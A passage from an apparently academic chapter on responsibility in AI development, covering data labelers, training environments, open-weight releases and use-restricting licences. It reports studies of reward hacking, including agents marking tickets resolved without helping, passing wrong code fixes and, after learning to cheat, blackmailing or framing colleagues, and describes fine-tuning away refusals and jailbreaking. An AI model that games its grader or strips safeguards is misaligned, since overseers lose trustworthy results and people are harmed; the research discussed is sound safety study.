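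Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. But Shapira and colleagues' reasoning implies that hard training can turn even a weak preference into a strong habit. In either case, the developer chooses the raters, words the question and decides how hard to train. Developers also use models as raters, giving them written criteria to follow. The Meta team picked values, such as supportiveness, that seemed likely to encourage flattery. Criteria that stressed those values produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than criteria that played them down. No labeler took part in that training, so only the people who wrote the criteria and ran the training could be held responsible for the result.

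### Workers who let a model do the work

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that several contractors had lost their jobs for using AI to do their training work. In such cases the developer pays for human judgement but receives AI output, which may also carry traits that nobody can see in the text, as in the experiments on subliminal learning.

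Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Forty-four of those 100 had noticed workers using language models, and six of the 44 had kept such answers in their data without any special treatment. These figures come from academic research, not commercial labelling, and include only the cases researchers noticed.

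Most of the researchers who noticed AI use had relied on writing style or unusual speed, and both can mislead. Copying and pasting doesn't prove AI use either. In the experiments reported in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), 30.7% of responses involved at least one copy or paste. A firm that dismisses workers because of such signs will dismiss some honest ones. It would do better to say clearly when workers may use AI, let them declare it without penalty, and tell the client how much of the data it doubts.

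### Training environments that reward cheating

An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, in which an agent attempts tasks and an automatic grader scores the results. Training then reinforces whatever scored well. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people in and around this industry. Several put the price of a task at roughly $200 to $2,000, and interviewees consistently raised cheating by models, known as reward hacking, as a top concern. Labelling firms now sell environments too, and in July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds them (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*).

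Auriel W, who has worked on this kind of training for Google's Gemini models, describes a customer-support task that rewards an agent for marking tickets "resolved". The agent learns to click the button whether or not it has helped anyone. Version B could start the same way. If an agent is told to tidy a folder and graded only on how few files remain, deleting them is the quickest way to a high score.

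Such faults are common. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked a language model for wrong bug fixes that would still pass the tests in 49 widely used coding tasks. It succeeded on 22.4% of them, and a newer model succeeded on 57.8%. Rajan also checked 873 fixes from data already used to train a coding agent. AI reviewers judged that 6.9% of these were wrong even though they had passed the tests, including one that dropped security checks from a service issuing login tokens. Another audit, in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), found ways to cheat in 22% of 1,860 tasks.

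Faulty training tasks may make a model misbehave in unrelated situations. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a model on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests and gave it hints about how to cheat. Models that learned to cheat then misbehaved more on unrelated tests, which included chances to blackmail someone and to frame a colleague. Misbehaviour did not increase in models trained on a repaired version of the environment. The set-up made cheating unusually tempting, so the result does not show how much harm an occasional faulty task would do.

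Builders can cheaply reduce the risk by attacking their own tasks before selling them. Rajan's checks on the 49 tasks cost $14.36 in model fees, or about 29 cents each. Under the Hand formula, skipping a precaution that costs so little would be hard to justify. But a task that resists today's models may not resist next year's, so the builder should test it again while it is on sale. Repairs need testing too, since 61.9% of the new tests that a language model wrote for Rajan rejected the correct solution. A builder that finds a fault should tell everyone who bought the task, which is much easier for it than for a charity that doesn't know who downloaded its dataset.

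The developer still has to read samples of what its model did during training, because the builder never sees them. Unlike the builder, the developer can also tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in the exercise. When Jose and Stastny did this, the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared, although another team found no benefit with different models.

Suing the builder would be difficult. An environment is more like a machine tool than a component, since it shapes the model without becoming part of the finished product. A negligence claim fits better than a claim over a defective component, but the stranger in version B would have to show that one faulty task among thousands caused the deletion.

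### What a worker can fairly be asked to do

Labelers owe honest work, which includes admitting when an example is too hard to judge. They should not deliberately spoil the data, and they should report plainly dangerous material, such as a picture of child abuse or usable instructions for a weapon. They can do all this without knowing the client or predicting what a model will do.

Each of these duties depends on the employer doing its part. Raters can admit uncertainty only if the form lets them and they don't lose pay for it. After losing her first project, Katya took another on a Sunday evening and worked until she had to sleep. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that changes in raters' state can bias their judgements and therefore the reward, so developers have a selfish reason to care about such hours. Raters also need a named person to report to and a secrecy agreement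 that plainly allows reporting.

By Lepora and Goodin's formula, most labelers would bear little blame for a later harm. They know little, many of them need the money, and each makes a tiny contribution to a purpose they do not share. A virologist hired to write questions about pathogens would bear more, because they can recognise a danger that Katya would miss and can probably afford to turn the job down.

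### Whistleblower laws and contractors

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, protects some people who report dangers, but hardly any labelers. An earlier draft covered both employees and contractors, according to a California Legislature analysis. The final text covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, which dates the change to early September 2025. The risk must also meet a threshold of fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The law would therefore not protect a labeler who uncovered an ordinary fraud, even one who was an employee.

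An older California law is more useful. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, it forbids employers to punish employees for reporting to the authorities what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. It could protect contractors if a court decided they were employees, perhaps of the labelling firm and the developer jointly. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) advises AI developers to check their contractors' practices, partly because California defines "employee" broadly.

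The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive goes further by protecting self-employed people and subcontractors' staff, and the AI Act applies it to reports of breaches of that Act. But these protections would do little for a worker in Nairobi whose Kenyan employer stops offering shifts.

### A labeler who suspects a military or fraudulent use

Suppose a firm asks a worker to outline vehicles in aerial photographs. The client could be a traffic planner, an insurer or an army. In 2019 *The Intercept* reported that gig workers had unknowingly labelled images for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. A worker who only suspects that a project is military has little to act on, and people disagree about whether helping an army is wrong. The firm can find out what the work is for, and it owes the worker an honest answer about whether the project is military and a chance to move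 to another one without losing pay.

Mislabelling the photographs on purpose would be a bad way to object, because the worker can't predict whether the resulting model would overlook a tank or mistake a bus for one. Refusing the work is safer for strangers, though it is harder on the worker.

Suppose the task is to rate messages that ask pensioners to confirm their bank details. Both a bank building a scam filter and a fraudster need such examples, but the bank would probably ask which messages are scams and the fraudster which message is more convincing. A worker told to favour the more convincing scam has good reason to stop and tell the firm. If the firm does nothing, it is fair to expect the worker to refuse further batches. Going to the police would be admirable, but it is a lot to demand of someone who has rent to pay and no legal protection against losing the job.

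The firm has much less excuse once it receives the report. It knows who the client is, can read the instructions itself, and may soon have near-certain knowledge. In Justice Sotomayor's view, a court can infer an intention to help from such knowledge. The firm should suspend the project until the client explains what the ratings are for, and end it if the explanation isn't credible.

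## Publishing model weights: marginal risk and the loss of control

A labelling firm that grows suspicious of a client can stop work, but the company in the invented case has no comparable way to stop the fraudster because it has already published its weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) identifies five features that distinguish open-weight models from models a developer keeps on its own servers. More people can get them, and users can adapt them freely and run them on their own machines. The developer can't take them back, and it can't see or moderate what people do with them.

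Honest people and fraudsters both benefit from the privacy and permanence of open weights. A hospital, for example, can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to another company. A scientist can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, whereas companies regularly retire the models they host.

### What a developer gives up

A developer that publishes weights can no longer close a criminal's account, filter requests or withdraw the model. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report to the US president from the Commerce Department's NTIA, cites Mistral AI, which released a model through BitTorrent. BitTorrent is a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it.

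Determined users can also remove a model's built-in refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers trained one of the company's models further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. The model stopped refusing almost entirely and did about as well as before on general tests.

The loss of control isn't always complete. The largest models need data-centre hardware, so many people use them through hosting companies, which know what they are running and could turn away abusive customers. Closed models aren't always safe either, since users can jailbreak them and thieves can steal their weights. But after an attack, the developer of a closed model can repair the safeguard for every user.

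### The marginal-risk test

Publishing a chemistry textbook is also irreversible, and few people would condemn it for that reason alone. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask how much risk an open-weight model adds to what people could already do. They break the question into six steps and work through two examples.

| Step | Finding flaws in software | Fake intimate images |
|---|---|---|
| Threat: who would do what? | Hackers, from individuals to states, search programs automatically for flaws they can exploit | Individuals and online groups make sexual pictures of real people without their consent |
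| Existing risk | Attackers already have free tools for this | People have long used Photoshop and, later, face-swapping programs |
| Existing defences | Defenders run the same tools and pay outsiders who report flaws | Platforms can take pictures down, but the software is everywhere |
| Added risk | No known case of criminals using an open model this way | Anyone can use a model tuned to one person's likeness, and real victims have come forward |
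| Ease of defence | Models help defenders too, and defenders know their own systems better | The models run on a phone or laptop, so only the tuned versions and the pictures are worth pursuing |
| Uncertainty | Assumes defenders will have the best tools and use them | Old models will stay in use even if new ones have better safeguards |

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" concluded in February 2024 that open models added little risk from automated detection of software vulnerabilities and a considerable amount from non-consensual intimate imagery. It also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against its six steps for assessing marginal risk and found six incomplete. An incomplete study may still be right, but it can't show by itself that open models have made people less safe.

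The company does fairly well on the test in version A. Fraudsters wrote persuasive letters before language models existed, spam filters catch some scams whoever wrote them, and the fraudsters could have used plenty of other models. The test covers only intentional misuse, so it doesn't apply to version B. In that version, the loss of control matters because the company can't fix copies already in use.

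Kapoor and colleagues don't present the test as enough to decide whether to publish. It doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of release, and it can't assess dangers nobody has thought of.

NTIA used the idea to advise the government. President Biden had asked in October 2023 whether the United States should restrict open weights, and NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met all three of these conditions:

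1. open weights make the risk greater than closed weights do;
2. large general-purpose models make it greater than other technology does, including search engines and smaller AI models;
3. future open models would make it greater than the ones already public.

NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out in the future. It recommended that the government not restrict open weights "at this time", but track how quickly open models catch up with closed ones and prepare to act.

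The third condition makes sense for a government considering a ban, because a ban can't remove files that thousands of people already have. But it would be a poor excuse for a developer, and NTIA warns that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute another.

### Compared with what?

The reassuring conclusion about hacking is now out of date. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a few days before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in one test, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network was small and had no active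 defenders, and its designers had deliberately left a way through. Many real small businesses are also poorly defended, but an attacker would first have to get inside their networks, and the test gave K3 that access.

The risk added by publishing K3 depends on what criminals could already use. K3 was a clear advance on the best earlier open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, which reached step 11 on average. The testers also ran the best American closed models with their safeguards switched off, to measure their full ability. Those models averaged 28.5 steps, and K3 was no advance on them, but criminals can't get the unprotected versions. The fair comparison is with what a criminal could get out of the protected versions before their developers notice, which the testers didn't measure.

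Another way to express the difference is in time. For AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in the same month, the institute gave models 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February on the short tasks and of the previous November on the networks. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released through most of 2025. (For AI ability in general, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a gap of four to eight months.)

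This is good evidence of what open models can do in a laboratory, but weak evidence of how many attacks will follow. AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the most out of them. However, two closed models had made an unusually large jump in April 2026, and the study doesn't show whether open models will match that as quickly.

A comparison of skill also leaves out price. One attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one attempt with a closed model, although it did not get as far each time.

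The lag gives defenders with access to the best closed models a few months to find and repair flaws before attackers can download something similar. It also suggests a way to count what one release adds. Suppose an open model lets criminals break into 20 more businesses a month, and a rival would have published an equally capable model five months later. The release then adds

5 × 20 = 100 break-ins.

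If a rival will release a comparable model tomorrow, publishing the weights today adds almost no risk. But that depends on a forecast by someone who wants to publish. If two companies each expect the other to release first, both can call their own contribution trivial, and criminals will get a model that neither company had to release.

### OpenAI's worst-case test and the rising baseline

Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tested how dangerous an attacker could make them. They used OpenAI's best methods to train copies of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed the attacker had skilled staff and computing worth millions of dollars, but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

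The extra training hardly improved the model's hacking, but it did improve the biology results, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. The tuned copy still scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on most of OpenAI's own tests, and about level with it on tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level, which in biology means giving novices real help in creating a known threat. The tuned copy generally scored higher than the other open-weight models of the time, but usually by a small margin. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to biological risk.

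The researchers hadn't tuned the rival models in the same way because they lacked the resources to tune every one. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, which is an acceptable flaw in a deliberately cautious test. A more serious limitation is that their training data and tools were fairly simple, and a better-prepared attacker might have got further.

The test also exposes a weakness in marginal risk that Wallace and colleagues themselves point out. Suppose every new open model is 5% more useful to attackers than the best one before it, and each developer reasonably regards 5% as negligible. After fifteen releases, the usefulness has grown by a factor of

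1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08.

It has more than doubled, and no developer has failed the test. Wallace and colleagues therefore want developers to also consider absolute risk, which is what the model could help someone do regardless of what else is available.

Once one developer has crossed an absolute limit, the others protect nobody by staying below it, and honest users go without the better models. A limit therefore works best if developers agree on it before any of them reaches it. After the agreement has failed, marginal risk is the better guide for a single developer. The developer that crosses first bears a special responsibility because it has changed the baseline for everyone else.

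### Models made for deepfakes

Evidence about fake intimate images covers what people have already built, while most of the evidence about hacking and biology concerns what models might do. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, searched two public sites and found almost 35,000 models that someone had tuned to produce pictures of an identifiable person. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of about 2,000 models examined more closely, 96% depicted women, some of whom had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. Someone could make such a model with as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a home computer.

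Hawkins and colleagues relied on names, tags and descriptions, and didn't generate any images for ethical reasons. They therefore measured the supply of these tools and can't say how many images people made with them or how many of those were sexual, although many labels made the purpose clear. The count also excludes privately shared models.

Stable Diffusion had been freely available for two years when Black Forest Labs released Flux, another open image model, in August 2024. The creation of deepfake models then sped up. Other causes may have contributed, but the timing suggests that a release may add risk even when a similar model is already available. A newer model may be easier to tune or produce more convincing pictures, and it attracts people who hadn't bothered before.

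NTIA's report mostly missed this problem because it considered only models with at least 10 billion parameters. The report acknowledges that people make fake intimate images and child abuse images with much smaller models. A size threshold was a reasonable guess about where catastrophic abilities would appear, but it excluded the models with the clearest record of harm.

The developers of the original image models couldn't withdraw them, but the site hosting most of the tuned versions could still remove those. In May 2025 Civitai said it would remove all deepfakes of identifiable people, according to an update to *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025), the researchers' own announcement. This wouldn't delete copies on people's computers, but it would make the models harder to find for casual users, who probably account for many of the 15 million downloads.

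### Who has to produce the evidence

NTIA in effect said that developers should go on publishing model weights until somebody produces a complete study of misuse, even if most existing studies are incomplete. It admitted, however, that evidence of a danger might appear only after a dangerous model was public. Waiting for evidence is often sensible for a closed model, because the developer can withdraw it after the first serious incident, but by then it is too late to withdraw open weights.

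A simple calculation shows what this is worth. Suppose a model would bring its users $10 million a month for a year, after which something better will replace it. There is a 10% chance that it would also enable crimes costing $500 million. Publishing at once is worth, on average,

12 × $10 million − 0.1 × $500 million = $70 million.

A two-month test would reveal whether the danger is real. If the developer runs the test and publishes only a safe model, the average value is

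0.9 × 10 × $10 million = $90 million.

So the developer should test first, even though publishing at once would do more good than harm on average. The two options are equally good when the chance of danger is 5%. Below that, delaying publication to test does more harm than it prevents. Real tests are less reliable than this one, so they are less valuable.

A developer should produce evidence about a model's safety before releasing the weights, either by testing them or by letting someone else do so, because usually nobody else has them. Requiring proof that the model is safe would be unreasonable, since no test can rule out every misuse and a developer held to that standard would never publish anything.

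Governments have tended to test too late. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on 8 July. CAISI found that the model would help users develop attacks on software and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. The model seemed to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models, but CAISI noted that people who run it themselves can get round its safeguards. A former State Department official writing for Just Security recalls that CAISI tested an earlier Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, within a week of its release, but that the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. Testing and publishing the results need not take long. The results for Moonshot's K3 appeared seven days after the company first offered the model online.

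### What a developer owes before release

The least controversial duty is to test the model in the forms attackers could give it. Developers used to report how often a new open model refused dangerous requests, but that rate is a poor guide to the risk from a model anyone can retrain. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that a rigorous assessment should cover the changes a malicious user could feasibly make. An internal safety group reviewed the results before that release, so the company that wanted to publish the model still made the final judgement.

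A test like OpenAI's costs far more than a university laboratory can spend, so the duty should grow with the model's abilities. Someone releasing a small model that is well behind existing ones could reasonably run a few public tests and compare the scores. For the company in the invented case, the most useful test would be a test for version B, in which the model works on dummy files and the company counts how often it deletes something it shouldn't.

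OpenAI's gradual release of GPT-2 was an early example of staged release, which lets people find problems while the developer still has some control. Moonshot offered K3 online first and planned to publish the weights within eleven days. That is a short time, given a view quoted by NTIA that research into a model's effects on society generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. Online access also can't show what people will do once they have removed the model's refusals. Giving the weights to selected researchers can show this, but Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA model, in 2023, as an example of how hard it is to enforce restrictions on who gets them.

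Model documentation, like a dataset's datasheet, mainly helps careful users. Kapoor and colleagues observe that nobody has settled how developers and users of open models should divide the work of making them safe. They ask developers to state which precautions they have taken and which they leave to others. If the company had written that it never tested its model as an agent with access to files, the fine-tuning service would have known to run that test before giving the customer a model that could reach other people's records.

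A duty to withhold model weights is the hardest to justify, because it deprives every honest user of them. As with dangerous data, the case for withholding is strongest when the possible harm is catastrophic, nothing comparable is public, and defences would take years to build. A developer can then keep the model on its own servers. The Next Web describes how Anthropic gives selected organisations early access to its hacking-capable models so that they can find and repair security flaws. The drawback is that the company chooses who gets protected first. A more hopeful option is to make the model safer to publish, for instance by leaving hazardous biology out of its training data.

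### The dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the price, and the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies replied with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Although Google and OpenAI sell mostly closed models, both signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), but Anthropic did not sign.

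The signatories argue that open weights let small firms and universities build on advanced models without paying top prices for every task, let customers keep their own data and avoid depending on one supplier, and lower costs through competition. They also argue that open weights help safety, because more people can look for faults in an open model and defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. In response, they propose more computing and shared tools for researchers, no "premature restrictions", and protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

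Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, responded three days later that the company had never wanted a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and pointed out that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals from using them. He wants mandatory testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to check for risks in hacking, biology and alignment. Most models from startups and universities would fall below the threshold for testing.

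The two sides disagree most about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers, which is the fifth step of the marginal-risk test. The answer probably differs by field. A company that finds a flaw in its software can often repair it within days, so giving defenders a good model quickly is valuable. Amodei's counterexample is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even if all went well. His argument is stronger on this point, because the letter generalises from software. But his claim about what future models could do with viruses is a forecast, and he says testing should settle it.

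They also disagree about when to introduce protections. Waiting for demonstrated harm suits fake intimate images, where the harm is plain and recurs every day, but it works poorly for a rare catastrophe, which would have to happen before the protections were introduced.

Critics doubt Anthropic's motives because it has never published a model's weights and cheap open models compete with what it sells. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses it of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. Companies on the other side also have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and several signatories earn money by hosting them. The more important criticism is that if a model had to have safeguards nobody could remove, no open-weight model could pass at present, so mandatory testing would amount to a ban. A fair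 rule would test what a modified model can do and allow harmless ones. Even that rule might be challenged in court, because it is unclear whether weights count as speech, as Vagle (2026) notes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, proposes giving American AI companies the antitrust protection they want so that they can work together against theft and other security threats. In exchange, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The think tank expects this to give businesses an American alternative to Chinese models that they can plan around, with competition between hosting companies pushing prices towards the cost of computing. The proposed "safe harbor" protects companies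 from antitrust claims and wouldn't affect a lawsuit by someone harmed by a model.

The independent evaluation would improve on OpenAI's arrangement, in which the company judged its own release. But if a company must publish a model by June and the evaluators find a problem in May, the deadline gives everyone involved a reason to call the problem small. The bargain would be safer if the company could meet its obligation by publishing an older or weaker model instead.

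The think tank also says that Chinese models are much easier to jailbreak and hijack than American ones. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, likewise wants the United States to build safer open models. Safer models would help honest users, because outsiders would find it harder to take over their agents. They would do much less about misuse, because a criminal can keep using the least restricted model available.

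For the same reason, American restraint may achieve little if Chinese companies keep publishing model weights, although Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks that export controls can still help at the right points. But Chinese companies may not continue. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for openness and for "security and controllability" in the same speech, and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that the government has yet to decide how to balance them. An American developer who defends a release by saying that a Chinese company would soon have published the same thing is therefore assuming that Beijing will keep allowing such releases.

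## Open-source licences and restrictions on use

A developer that can't recall its weights can still attach conditions to them. Copyright gives an author the exclusive right to copy, change and distribute a work. Anyone else needs permission, called a licence, which the author can grant on conditions. The widely used MIT licence allows almost anything as long as the copyright notice and the licence stay with every copy. Someone who ignores such a condition has no permission, so their copying infringes copyright. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court applied this reasoning to a company that had copied free model-railway software without the required credits.

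A use restriction limits what people may do with a model or dataset once they have it, for instance by forbidding fraud.

### Why open-source licences allow every use

The free software movement's Freedom 0 rules out restrictions on use, and the leaders of the deepfake project cited it to defend their own licence. The Open Source Definition, which the non-profit Open Source Initiative maintains, also excludes any licence that discriminates against people, groups or fields of activity.

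In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, Richard Stallman gives the free software movement's reasons for rejecting restrictions on use. He argues that a ban on fraud is superfluous because fraud is already a crime and a free licence protects nobody from prosecution. A ban on torture would fail because licensors depend on courts to enforce licences, and a state that tortures people can get the case dismissed. Other bans would cover lawful activities that people disagree about. For example, the animal-rights group PETA once proposed a licence that would forbid using software to hurt vertebrates, but Stallman supports medical experiments on animals. He thinks software developers should not control what people do with their programs, just as a pen maker should not control what people write.

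Restrictions also accumulate when people combine programs. Suppose a system has 100 components, and each has an independent 2% chance of forbidding some lawful activity. The chance that at least one forbids it is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

Stallman expects users would give up on such a system and buy proprietary software. The problem of differing bans is smaller for AI products, which often rely on only one or two models, and it would disappear if every licensor used the same list. Vague wording is harder to avoid. If a licence forbids medical advice, a nurse can't be sure whether it allows using the model to rewrite a leaflet about doses in plainer language.

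Stallman still leaves developers free to decide which features to build. They may also keep a program to themselves, which wrongs nobody, according to the GNU Project's *Free Software Is Even More Important Now*. On this view, the company in the invented case may withhold its model or leave hazardous biology out of the training data, but it may not publish the weights while forbidding certain uses.

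### Responsible AI Licences

By contrast, *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposes legally enforceable clauses that let developers and data contributors decide how others may reuse their work. Licences with such clauses are called Responsible AI Licences (RAIL).

The licence released with Stable Diffusion in 2022 is typical of licences that restrict use. It forbids people to use the model to break the law, exploit children, harass anyone, spread falsehoods to hurt others, give medical advice, or make fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights. Anyone who passes on the model, or a model derived from it, must impose the same restrictions on the next user. A model trained to imitate the original's output counts as derived. Google's terms for its Gemma models, which Laufer and colleagues quote, similarly require anyone who shares a derivative to include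 a copy of the agreement.

The moral argument for such clauses is that people may refuse to take part in what they think is wrong. A researcher who would not work for a company that tracks political dissidents has the same reason not to give that company a model. Stallman's comparison with pens misses this point, because the researcher is refusing to help, not claiming authority over everything the company does.

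But Stallman is right that a ban adds little where the law already forbids the conduct. Clauses add more when they forbid lawful activities, such as some kinds of surveillance, but people disagree most about those. A developer that forbids them imposes its own moral judgement on everyone who builds on the model, including people who had no say in it.

*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) examined more than 170,000 model repositories and interviewed researchers who had released well-known models under licences that restrict use. It found that these restrictions were spreading without standard wording, and warned that having many versions could confuse users and make the restrictions less effective. It also accepted that some fields, such as medicine, need their own clauses. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025)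 reported that 12.1% of models had Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), compared with 61.5% that had open-source licences. It compared 25 standard clauses with the wording of popular licences and found that licensors had added, dropped and rewritten many of them.

The Open Source Initiative sided with Stallman in October 2024, when it published a definition of open-source AI. Under the definition, ADMIN Magazine's *Open Source AI Definition Now Available* reports, people must be free to study, modify and share the system, and to use it "for any purpose and without having to ask for permission". A model under a RAIL licence therefore doesn't qualify. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition* justifies these freedoms by the benefits people gained when earlier licences removed barriers to using and improving software. Those benefits are a good reason to value unrestricted models,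 but they don't show that a developer wrongs anyone by publishing a restricted model without calling it open source. The name has some legal importance, because the EU's AI Act exempts certain models under free licences from some of its duties.

### What leading open-weight models allow

The licences of 2026 restrict commercial use more than harmful use. The American and European terms below come from two articles on the German AI news site KIberblick, *Amazon Ergo* (2026) and *Mistral Large 4* (2026). The terms for Kimi K3 come from the licence Moonshot AI published with the weights, and those for DeepSeek's model come from Huxiu.

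| Model | Limits on what people use it for | Commercial conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ergo (Amazon, United States) | A list of bans, including fraud, attacks on other people's systems and deliberately bypassing the model's safeguards; human oversight and testing for decisions about credit, medicine, jobs or law | Companies that sell access to hosted models need a separate contract if their whole group earns $20 million or more in 12 months |
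| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, China) | Users must obey the law | A similar $20 million rule for hosting companies; the largest products must display the model's name |
| Mistral Large 4 (Mistral, France) | No extra conditions for ordinary products | Any company that sells access to hosted models needs a separate licence for commercial use, whatever it earns |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (DeepSeek, China) | None | None |

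Some of these companies used to impose fewer conditions. Mistral (2025) released its previous large model under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Moonshot's 2025 licence for Kimi K2 added only one condition to the MIT text, requiring very large products to show the model's name (Willison, 2026). Huxiu reports that Alibaba's licence for Qwen3.8-Max goes further than K3's by requiring large companies to negotiate before they use the model for coding or office assistants, which would compete with Alibaba's own. These developers seem much more interested in protecting their income than in restricting uses on moral grounds.

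According to Huxiu, the licence for H3, a video model from another Chinese company, MiniMax, doesn't cover the United States, the European Union, Britain or South Korea. A MiniMax employee attributed the American exclusion to a copyright lawsuit by Hollywood studios, and the company cited changing regulation for the others. The exclusions may reduce MiniMax's legal exposure, but they do little to protect third parties, because someone in Jakarta can still make a fake video of a person in Los Angeles.

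A model with a short licence can still have safeguards. Mistral tested how often open models refused malicious requests about hacking. Its own model refused 96.6% of them, Kimi K3 94% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 51%. The licences of the first two don't list any banned uses. Users can train a model to stop refusing, but that takes more effort than ignoring a licence.

### Can a developer enforce a ban?

A licensor can only license what it has a right to forbid, and developers may have no copyright in their weights. American copyright law requires a human author and at least a little originality, but a training procedure sets the weights automatically. The expense of training makes no difference, because the Supreme Court held in 1991 that hard work alone does not create copyright. A developer's staff choose the data, the network's design and the training method, but copyright doesn't cover methods,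 and it is hard to find the staff's creative expression in billions of numbers. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) concludes that weights are largely not copyrightable. A developer might therefore infringe a novelist's copyright by publishing weights that contain a memorised novel, yet have no copyright of its own in the same file.

Even if a model's copyright is valid, breaking a use restriction in its licence might not infringe that copyright. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that World of Warcraft players who used a program to play the game for them broke their contract but did not infringe copyright, because the ban on such programs had nothing to do with copying, changing or distributing the game. A ban on using a model to write scam letters is also unrelated to those acts.

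The developer would then have to rely on contract law, which binds only people who agreed to the terms. Someone who clicks "accept" before downloading a model has probably agreed, but someone who gets the file from a friend may not have. Federal copyright law can also override a contract claim that would in effect create a new copyright. Damages for breach of contract normally compensate the licensor for its own loss. When the fraudster in version A takes a pensioner's savings, the company loses nothing, and the pensioner normally can't sue under the licence because they are not a party to it. A court could order the fraudster to stop using the model, but someone would have to find the fraudster first, and the police could then make an arrest anyway.

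Henderson and Lemley found many examples of people breaking AI companies' terms. The companies had suspended some accounts, but none had sought damages or an injunction in court. Commercial conditions are more likely to work because they apply to large businesses that are easy to find. In August 2026, Huxiu cited a Reuters report that Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their income from hosting K3. Unlike a fraudster, a cloud company has a relationship with the developer to protect, and it may prefer to pay rather than find out in court whether copyright covers weights.

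Ergo's ban on bypassing safeguards is an early test. Amazon published the model on 1 December 2026, and KIberblick reported the next day that versions with the safeguards removed were already on Hugging Face. Amazon at least knows where these copies are and could ask Hugging Face to remove them, although a formal copyright notice would depend on Amazon having a copyright. Hugging Face can also act under its own rules, whoever owns the weights.

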